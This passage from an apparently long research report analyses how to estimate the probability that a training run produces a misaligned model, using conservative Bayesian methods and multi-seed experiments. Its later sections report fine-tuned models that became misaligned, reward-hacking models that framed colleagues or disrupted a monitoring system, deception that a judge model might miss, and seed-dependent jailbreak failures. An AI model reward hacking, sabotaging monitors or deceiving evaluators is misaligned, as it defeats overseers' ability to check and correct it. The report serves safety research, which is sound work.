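In the simplest case, confidence that p is at most b falls to zero after one misaligned run, and no number of later clean runs can restore it. The run proves that p is not zero, and because the developer stated no other belief, the worst prior can put all the remaining probability above b. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a lower limit on the failure rate. For self-driving cars, they suggest that even perfect software cannot prevent every fatal accident, since a tyre or an engine may fail. The belief in a low failure rate then applies to values above zero, so it can survive a failure.

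### Forecasting the next run

A developer may be more interested in whether the next run will be misaligned than in whether p is below 1%. This question has a different worst prior, which puts the doubt at an intermediate value of p, low enough to explain the clean runs but high enough to make misalignment in the next run a real risk. If the doubt were just above 1%, the next run would be very unlikely to be misaligned, and the clean runs have already ruled out values near 100%.

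With θ at 50% and ten clean runs, the worst-case value of p is about 11.5%, and the chance that the next run is misaligned is at most 2.6%, down from 50% before any runs. With θ at 90%, ten clean runs reduce the worst-case chance from 10% to 0.4%. A few clean runs therefore help much more with forecasting the next run than with supporting a claim that p is below 1%.

Salako and Muhammad solve a general form of this problem. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives a prior probability for each. Their theorem gives the lowest probability that the next m tests will all succeed, for any number of past successes and failures. The worst prior always puts all of an interval's probability at a single point, so a computer can find it quickly. As the intervals get narrower, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

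In a comparison with a uniform prior, the conservative method used only three intervals, each with its probability under that prior. To reach a 99% chance that software would handle its next 46 demands correctly, the complete uniform prior required 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative method required between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the assessor placed the boundary between the upper two intervals. It required up to about 52,000 for two other goals that also take 4,602 tests under the uniform prior.

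The conservative method needs additional tests because it leaves the shape of the prior open. The uniform prior spreads belief evenly within each interval, and most values in the highest interval would have produced a failure quickly. The conservative method allows all the belief in that interval to be placed on one unfavorable value. By the method's formula, that value is about 0.00024 for the first goal when the upper boundary is 0.0001.

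Stating too little has a worse effect if some tests fail. With only two intervals, one failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many tests succeed. Salako and Muhammad think this correctly reflects weak evidence, because the assessor has stated nothing that rules out software that almost always fails. To avoid this result, the assessor needs at least three intervals and good evidence that the failure probability is small but not zero.

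### When more clean runs lower confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if a conservative assessor has some doubt about this, a long series of successes can eventually make them less confident in the software.

The model has two unknowns. One is the probability that a test fails, which corresponds to p. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is larger than p, failures and successes tend to come in groups, and if λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first.

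In that extreme case, the first test is clean with probability 1 − p and the rest are then certain to be clean, so the probability of n clean tests is 1 − p for any n. If the tests were independent, the probability would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows unless p is zero.

Suppose the assessor believes that p is at most ε with probability θ, and that the results are positively correlated with some small probability φ. The worst prior attaches φ to a value of p just above the limit b, with λ equal to 1. At first, clean tests mainly remove weight from the hypothesis that p is above b and the tests are independent, so confidence rises. Once that hypothesis has lost most of its weight, the main remaining hypotheses are a low p with independent tests and a p just above b with perfect correlation. Each new clean test takes a little more weight from the first and none from the second, so confidence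 falls, and it approaches zero if testing continues long enough.

If p can be exactly zero, the first hypothesis also fits any number of clean tests without losing weight. Confidence then never falls, but it cannot rise above θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ). The table applies the model to training runs, with θ = 50%, b = 1% and φ = 5%.

| Clean runs | Tests certainly independent, ε = 0.1% | 5% belief in correlation, ε = 0.1% | 5% belief in correlation, p may be zero |
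|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.3% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| 100 | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| 450 | 98% | 85% | 90% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 79% | 91% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 33% | 91% |

Confidence peaks at about 85% in the third column, so no number of clean runs would raise it to 95%. Doubt about correlation has very little effect after ten runs because it is small compared with the other doubts. It would matter sooner to an assessor with weaker prior evidence. If the remaining 50% of belief is entirely that the runs are correlated, confidence is 50.2% after one clean run and back to 50.0% after ten.

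Salako and Zhao show that a slight doubt about independence can matter greatly in long tests. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is sure the tests are independent can put the 99% upper limit on the failure probability at 0.000047. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, the limit rises to 0.1. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), the assessor supplies a complete prior for the failure probability and is unsure only about independence, but assuming independence could still make the assessment far too optimistic.

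A faulty test can produce perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao mention test sets in which every case is too easy and checking procedures that miss errors. A judge model that never detects a certain kind of deception would likewise give a clean result for every training run, whatever p is. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they revisit their earlier argument. Faster computers have made very long tests practical, so doubts about whether the tests work now limit confidence more than the number of tests does.

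Other evidence can settle that kind of doubt, though more clean runs cannot. Each planted misaligned model that the tests catch makes it less likely that they would pass everything. In Salako and Zhao's model, a few real failures can have the same effect, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation, under which every test would give the same result. With enough later successes, confidence can then approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required.

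### What could justify θ

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. An assessor could find the share of these that proved free of faults after long use, then lower it somewhat to allow for weaknesses in the data. This is possible in principle for ordinary software, because many copies of the same program run for years and its faults gradually show up.

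Large training procedures leave a much poorer record, since developers usually complete each one only once. Suppose a company has used twenty procedures and obtained one aligned model from each. If p had been 1% for each procedure, all twenty models would have been aligned 82% of the time, so the record is weak evidence that any of the procedures had a p below 1%, let alone zero. The company may not even know that all the models were aligned, given how often the AuditBench agent missed hidden behaviours. Repeating each procedure hundreds of times would give a better record, but developers can afford this only for small models, and they would then have to argue that the results carry over to large ones.

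Knowledge of how misalignment arises could also support θ. For example, if reward hacking is a known cause, a developer who has thoroughly searched the training tasks for exploitable flaws and found none has some reason to think this cause is absent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue similarly that because careful engineering aims to remove faults altogether, evidence of it supports the belief that a system has no faults more strongly than it supports any particular failure rate.

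Such an argument covers only the causes the developer has thought of. Suppose there are five possible causes of misalignment and the developer is 95% sure that each is absent. The conservative value of θ is 75%, because the five 5% doubts may not overlap, in which case they add up to 25%. Causes that nobody has identified would lower θ further.

Supporters of these methods can reply that developers have to make such judgements anyway. A company that releases a model after a few clean runs is already relying on a belief about p. Stating θ lets others challenge that belief and see how much the decision depends on it. Supporters can also point to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which notes that fairly high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the necessary road testing to a feasible amount. For training runs, raising θ from 50% to 90% reduces the number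 needed for the 1% limit from 293 to 75.

Expert judgement can lead to a weaker claim, as it did in the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the reactor's emergency shutdown software had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant, including a simpler backup system, found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, and regulators approved the software on that basis. Extensive statistical testing later supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

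However, experts are often wrong. Littlewood contrasts the good safety records of recent airliners with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent, and cites research showing that physicists tend to be overconfident in their own measurements. AI developers also have a commercial interest in a high θ, and there are few completed projects against which to check their judgement.

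A more basic objection is that the prior largely determines the answer. After ten clean runs, the worst-case confidence that p is at most 1% is never more than 2.5 percentage points above the prior confidence θ. A sceptic who starts at 20% ends at 21.7%, and an optimist who starts at 90% ends at 90.9%, so the runs barely reduce their disagreement. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior will strongly influence the result when the required reliability is very high. The forecast for the next run also depends on the prior, but the clean runs change it much more. The worst-case chance of misalignment falls from 80% to 6.6% for the sceptic and from 10% to 0.4% for the optimist.

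Developers can show how much a conclusion depends on the prior by reporting the evidence from the runs separately. In the simplest model, n clean runs multiply the odds that p is zero rather than just above b by 1/(1 − b)ⁿ. This factor does not depend on θ, so readers can apply it to their own prior odds. Ten clean runs give a factor of only 1.1 for a limit of 1%, but about 20 for a limit of 26%, which is enough to raise confidence from 50% to 95%.

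## Small models trained hundreds of times

When runs are cheap, researchers can directly measure the probability that a run produces a given outcome by repeating the training hundreds of times and counting how often the outcome occurs. Several groups have done this with small models, changing only the seed. Most were studying how models acquire abilities, and none counted misaligned language models. Even so, their experiments show how outcomes are distributed across seeds, which a handful of large runs cannot.

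### One maze agent in 512

In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem. If its designers had wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, though it could still navigate mazes well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) simplified the mazes, which shortened a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seeds learned to reach a yellow line. When they had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most still moved through the maze efficiently. This is probably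 because an agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find the line through either. An agent that looks for red will find it in a yellow gem but not in a green line. The training doesn't strongly favour either channel, so which one an agent uses depends largely on its seed.

They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. Agent-439 was the only capable agent with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

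One agent in 512 is a rate of about 0.2%. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a two-sided 95% interval from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so even with 512 runs, the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound.

The interval also assumes that someone chose the behaviour before looking at the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead searched their results for anything unusual, by sorting the table and running clustering tools. Their appendix lists nine other odd agents from the same 512, including one whose oddity they put down to chance. Suppose that 500 behaviours would have struck them as odd, each with a true probability of 1 in 50,000. About five of these would typically appear among 512 agents. Each would seem to have a rate of 1 in 512, and the interval would exclude the true rate for all of them, because its lower end is more than twice that rate. To get a valid estimate, a researcher would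 have to settle on a description of the behaviour and then train new agents. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a second set of 512 would include at least one such agent 63% of the time.

In the example, each of the 500 behaviours is extremely rare, but the chance that an agent has at least one of them is about 1%. Similarly, misalignment can take many forms, and p covers every form that meets the criterion.

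Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents in similar mazes but used 190 different training sequences of goals and distracting objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Changing the tasks or their order could therefore considerably alter a rate such as 1 in 512.

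### Two clusters of outcomes

As developers build larger language models, scores on some tests stay near zero and then jump. Some researchers think models can learn the tested ability only once they reach a certain size, while others attribute the jump to all-or-nothing scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose that whether a training run learns such an ability depends partly on luck, and that the odds change gradually with model size.

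To test this, they trained small transformers to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and to count from one number to another, using 250. The addition models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and then tested on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, their scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster.

As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score, however, jumped when the high-scoring cluster became larger than the low-scoring one. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common outcome changes from failure to success, although the probability of success has risen by only ten percentage points.

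Highly successful runs appeared abruptly, once the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the components that look up earlier parts of the text). On the counting task, one-layer models of every width scored near-perfectly on sequences of the trained length but never did well on longer ones. If misalignment has a similar threshold, models below it will show no misalignment however many seeds a developer tries.

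A larger model is also not always more likely to train successfully. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models without adding layers, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose. The average score of the successful runs improved throughout.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the model's largest loss on any one token, a continuous measure of how badly it predicted that piece of text. The addition runs still formed two clusters, so the clusters did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

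Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixes of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 repeats for some results on the larger model. Guessing on the exam scores 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not answer in the required format.

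| Model | Exam questions in the training mix | Scores across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

If none of 80 runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is still 3.7%. These runs also share a pretrained model, so they don't capture variation from pretraining. The distribution of general training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups.

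Another of their experiments is closer to a choice between goals. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different answers for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In one setting with 80 seeds, most six-layer models followed the correct rule on new sentences of this kind, but some followed the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

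*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found similar groups among 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of parentheses were balanced. All were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, some models applied the correct nesting rule and others only compared the two counts. A few one-layer models based their answers only on the first symbol, which they did not do on ordinary strings. The number of layers, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the seed all affected which rule a model learned.

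### What one run per size misses

Studies of how models change with size usually train one model at each size. A single run will most likely show the common outcome, so these studies can easily miss a rare outcome that is becoming more likely. Suppose that p, the probability that a run produces a misaligned model, is 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has an 83% chance of seeing no misaligned run, even though p has risen tenfold. With 200 runs at each size, the expected numbers of misaligned runs would be 2, 4, 10 and 20, and the trend would be clear. If p then passed 50% at a fifth size, misalignment would seem sudden to the developer who had trained only one model at each size.

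Averaging a few runs does not solve the problem. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning of a language model, RoBERTa-large, on 2,000 examples with different seeds. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the acceptable level, some close to chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored.

A developer with five runs of that recipe would see no failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵). In that case, the five scores would be close together, and a bell curve fitted to them would give a score near chance a probability of almost zero. The developer can learn little about a separate group of failures from the spread of ordinary runs, as with the few seeds behind Nadaf's standard deviation.

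### Outliers among fifty language models

The PolyPythias models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, come closer to realistic pretraining. To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues used four tests on which every model beat chance, and looked for seeds that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, 410 million parameters. These were also the only runs whose training loss spiked.

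Two of the 50 runs were outliers, a rate of 4% with a two-sided 95% interval of 0.5% to 14%. Both outliers were at the largest size, which is weak evidence that larger models are less stable, a trend nobody had predicted. If two outliers fell at random among the 50 runs, they would share a size 18% of the time and would both be at the largest size 4% of the time.

The two-standard-deviation rule works only when bad runs are rare. If three of ten seeds were equally bad and the other seven equally good, the bad seeds would raise the standard deviation so much that each would lie only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule would flag none of them. A fixed failure criterion avoids this problem.

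Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for early warnings by using statistics of each model's weights to divide training into phases. The two outlier runs departed from the usual sequence of phases long before their test scores dropped. However, reliably predicting a run's final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much compute by stopping the run.

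Other recipes fail much more often. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight language-model runs that differed only in initial weights and data order. Three did not converge and had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five were between 19.0 and 19.7. The recipe was ordinary, so a developer cannot assume that a failure rate from someone else's pretraining applies to their own.

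In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues returned to the Pythia models to find out when each run acquires an ability. They gave the models a list of numbers followed by most of the same list again, and looked for the first saved checkpoint in each run whose top prediction for the next number was correct. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, but at different times. Larger models learned earlier on average.

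The ability appeared suddenly, at the same time as attention patterns that pick out the previous number and the matching place earlier in the list. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, which gave the earlier checkpoint most of the performance it lacked. Apparently, a run acquires the ability when the right patterns happen to form, and they form sooner in larger models.

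Even the ten successes out of ten depend on the test, which used a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues used several prompts for the 410-million-parameter models, they listed only seven runs that solved them all. They also note that they studied only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

If misalignment also begins at a random time, p depends on the length of training. Suppose that in each tenth of training, a model that is still aligned has a 0.1% chance of becoming permanently misaligned. The probability of misalignment is then about 0.5% halfway through training and 1% at the end. A model with a clean checkpoint at the halfway point would still have about a 0.5% chance of becoming misaligned by the end.

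### Why most variation is harmless

Other evidence, however, suggests that the seed hardly matters. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points between runs. Nearly all of this variation was noise from the choice of test images. When Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points.

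To separate real differences from noise, Jordan first works out how much accuracy would vary if each run's errors on different images were independent. Let n be the number of test images and εᵢ the share of runs that misclassify image i. Each image then contributes a variance of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the accuracy. Any variance beyond this means that some runs are better across many images at once, so

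real variance between runs ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

A correction factor of n/(n − 1) makes almost no difference with 10,000 images. The real standard deviation was 0.033 points, so about 95% of the observed variance was noise.

A standard deviation this small does not by itself exclude rare bad runs. If one run in 1,000 lost a full percentage point and all the others were identical, the standard deviation would also be about 0.03 points. Jordan's 60,000 runs exclude this case, because about 60 of them would have averaged 93.4%, but the worst run reached about 93.6%. A developer with ten runs and the same standard deviation could not exclude it.

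Jordan's finding is compatible with the clusters because it concerns test images that resemble the training images. Training rewards every run for doing well on such images, so the runs end up nearly equal. It constrains their behaviour on other inputs much less, so different solutions can give different answers there. Jordan shows this with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The real standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, which is 58 times the variance. The parentheses models were also almost equally accurate on familiar strings but differed sharply on unfamiliar ones.

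There are exceptions even for familiar data. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times on one task, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of language models pretrained from different seeds converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. Larger models trained from different seeds also grew more alike late in training, but smaller ones never did.

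Misalignment is a concern mainly in situations that training covers poorly, such as a chance to deceive someone without being caught. Similar scores on ordinary tests are therefore poor evidence that p is small. Jordan's method is still useful for checking whether a run's unusual score reflects a real difference or chance in the selection of test questions.

A simpler check is to test the run again on new questions, although differences between seeds on one test set do not always appear on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares image classifiers trained with different seeds by how often a mathematical proof guarantees that tiny changes to an image will not alter the answer. The seeds' results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.966 for handwritten digits, but as low as 0.311 for a second dataset, Mars Frost.

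### From toy failures to misalignment

Even hundreds of runs have limited power to detect rare outcomes. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the probability of an outcome that occurred in none of the runs, assuming the outcome was defined in advance and the test would always detect it.

| Experiment | Runs per configuration | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers (Jordan) | 60,000 | 0.005% |
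| ImageNet classifiers (Jordan) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Agents seeking a white line (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | 512 | 0.6% |
| Counting models (Zhao and colleagues) | 250 | 1.2% |
| Addition models (Zhao and colleagues) | 200 | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 models with reset layers (Zhao and colleagues) | 80 | 3.7% |
| Pythia models of one size (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 | 26% |

Only the CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained enough times to bound a probability below 1 in 1,000. Most of the striking results concern failures that occurred in at least a tenth of runs, and much rarer failures may not arise in the same way.

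The failures in these experiments also differ from misalignment in a large model. A transformer that cannot add 40-digit numbers lacks an ability and does not hide it. The maze agents did learn different goals, but their training rewarded those goals equally. Developers of language models train against many kinds of misaligned behaviour, which could make it rarer than these experiments suggest, or could teach some models to conceal it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment with many seeds most closely related to safety. It found that how often safety-trained models fail to refuse harmful requests depends partly on the pretraining run, not only on its data.

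These rates cannot be assumed to hold for a large model, since even in the toy tasks the probability of success changed with model size, sometimes in both directions. But small models could be used to test methods that need far fewer runs. If thousands of runs have established that an outcome has a probability of 1%, researchers can check whether such a method gives the same figure.

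## Language models fine-tuned a few times each

Researchers have come closest to measuring p for misalignment itself by fine-tuning existing language models several times each, usually on data or tasks that they expect to cause misalignment. With two to ten seeds per configuration, these experiments can show that chance sometimes decides the outcome, but they can't show how often it does.

### Twelve models on two seeds

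Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models from four families, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each run made one pass through 5,400 code examples, in about 40 steps. To test a model, they gave it the beginnings of 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score three completions of each from 0 to 10 for alignment.

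Two models were misaligned on both seeds, three on one and six on neither. The twelfth, Llama-3.1-8B, was clean on one seed and has no result for the other. The table covers the five models with at least one misaligned run. The difference is the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. The last clean checkpoint is the latest one at which this difference was not statistically significant.

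| Model | Seed | Difference in score | Misaligned at the end | Last clean checkpoint (of 40 steps) | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 100 | 3.06 | Yes | 8 | 93.3% |
| | 200 | 4.42 | Yes | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | Yes | 24 | 96.6% |
| | 200 | 1.21 | Yes | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 | No | – | – |
| | 200 | 2.06 | Yes | 28 | 87.2% |
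| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 100 | 1.34 | No | – | – |
| | 200 | 2.29 | Yes | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100 | 0.34 | No | – | – |
| | 200 | 1.00 | Yes | 32 | 100% |

At their last clean checkpoints, the seven misaligned runs had learned 93% of the task on average, so misalignment mostly appeared after the models could already write insecure code. Stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task in five of the seven runs. (A delay like this could also supply the intermediate levels that multilevel splitting needs.)

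In the three models with one misaligned run out of two, that run crossed the line late, after step 28, 32 or 36. Somewhat shorter training would probably have left both of each model's seeds clean, and longer training might have made both misaligned. For these models, a p near 50% may therefore hold only for a narrow range of training lengths.

Classifying each run as simply misaligned or clean also makes the seeds look more different than they were. All five models had a positive difference on both seeds, and the clean Llama run had a p-value of 0.051 against a cutoff of 0.05. The clean DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run had a larger difference than either misaligned Qwen3-235B run, but its measurement was noisier. Schreiber and Goldstein report that correcting for the number of tests reduces the number of misaligned runs from seven to six out of 23.

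Two runs give only loose bounds on p for any one model. If both are misaligned, the lower 95% confidence bound on p is √0.05, or 22%. If both are clean, the upper bound is 78%. If one is misaligned and the other is clean, the lower bound is 2.5% and the upper bound is 97.5%.

Other experiments suggest that seeds matter less when the training data strongly favour misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good and bad advice in several fields, with three seeds for each dataset. Only the models trained on bad advice became misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong examples of runs that learned the data equally well but were better aligned.

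### Reward hacking on two seeds

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that models that learned to hack Anthropic's real coding tasks later behaved badly in unrelated tests. The models got information about the hacks either from their prompts or from synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts.

Because outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). In the synthetic-document version, they trained four models on about 70,000 documents describing three hacks, then gave each a short stage of instruction training. They then ran reinforcement learning twice on each model, with different seeds,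 using coding problems where the hacks worked but the prompts did not mention them.

Both Olmo models learned to hack on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did on either seed, so the choice of model decided the outcome in all eight runs. The table shows how misaligned the four hacking runs became. The overall score combines several tests, including one of whether the model will frame a colleague and one of whether it will disrupt a system that monitors it.

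| Model | Seed | Overall misalignment score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| | 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B | 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| | 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The overall scores differed between seeds by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one. Differences on individual behaviours were larger but partly cancelled out. At both sizes, the model trained with the first seed framed colleagues more often, and the one trained with the second disrupted monitors more often. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which covered eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which misaligned behaviours they showed. A developer concerned mainly about one behaviour, such as sabotage of monitoring,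 should therefore estimate p for that behaviour separately.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be learned about seeds from the four scores. Golechha and colleagues picked the test checkpoint by hand, choosing one just after hacking peaked. The Olmo 7B control drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the hacks disabled, which makes the effect of hacking on that model less certain. For Olmo 32B, training on the documents had already raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Both seeds started from that same document-trained model, so the gap between them doesn't include any variation from the document training.

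More seeds can reveal outcomes that two seeds would probably miss. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with ten seeds. Seven runs ended in reward hacking, two collapsed and solved nothing, and one counted as honest.

### Measuring the spread between seeds

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, by an amount that depends on the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on each of two general-purpose instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every combination. After four passes through one dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one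 seed and 82% with another, the largest gap between seeds.

Part of this gap comes from randomness in the sampled answers, since scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly. A model may also fulfill unsafe requests only because it has lost its tendency to refuse, without pursuing misaligned aims.

Five seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and three give a much rougher one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test, which measures ability, not alignment. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

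The interval comes from a standard result about bell curves. If s is the standard deviation of n runs and σ is the true value, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, called chi-squared. For three runs, it lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of studies. Solving for σ at each end gives

4.4 × √(2/7.38) = 2.3 and 4.4 × √(2/0.0506) = 27.7.

Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to between 3.0 and 8.0.

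However, the three scores do not look much like a bell curve. Two are almost equal and the third is far lower, which the paper interprets as a possible failure affecting about one run in three. One failure in three runs gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 91% for the failure rate, so this interpretation leaves just as much uncertainty.

The spread also depended on what the researchers measured. All three models consistently reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Runs that agree on one measure of behaviour may still differ widely on another.

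### Pooling runs from different models

When each model has only two runs, a developer may want to combine results across models. Complete pooling treats all the runs as if they shared one p, while no pooling estimates each model's p from its own runs alone. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each model its own p but assumes that every p comes from a shared distribution, which the analyst estimates from the data (*Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, 2025).

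The beta-binomial model is the usual version for counts of failures. Researchers already use it to evaluate finished systems. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses it to stabilize accuracy estimates for tasks with few questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits mixtures of beta distributions to repeated tests of a single AI system on a small budget.

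Applied to training runs, the model assumes that each language model's p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average p is a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b means that the models are more alike. If k of a model's n runs are misaligned, the estimate of its p is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

This is the estimate the model would get from its own runs plus a misaligned runs and b clean runs borrowed from the others.

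Schreiber and Goldstein's counts are enough to fit such a model, though they did not fit one. Of the eleven language models with two seeds, both runs were misaligned in two, one run in three, and neither in six. The beta-binomial model reproduces these proportions exactly when a is about 0.54 and b is about 1.15.

| Misaligned runs out of two | Number of models | Estimate of p, no pooling | Partial pooling | Complete pooling |
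|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 69% | 32% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 42% | 32% |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 15% | 32% |

Partial pooling avoids the implausible conclusion that a model with two clean runs has a p of zero. But two runs from each of eleven models give little information about how much p varies between models. If all eleven had the same p of 32%, the observed counts would still be about half as likely as under the best fit. Treating the fitted a and b as known therefore understates the uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on a and b, but with so few models that prior strongly affects the result.

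The problem is worse when nothing has failed. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models ten times each, and none of the 200 runs failed. The table gives the 95% upper bound on p for the first run of a new model from the same population, under different assumptions about how much the models vary. The middle column shows how strongly failures would cluster if p equaled the bound.

| Assumption about the models | Chance that a model's second run is misaligned if its first is | Upper bound on p for a new model |
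|---|---|---|
| All have the same p | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Vary moderately (a + b = 10) | 11% | 2.1% |
| Vary widely (a + b = 1) | 53% | 5.0% |
| Each is always or never misaligned | 100% | 14% |

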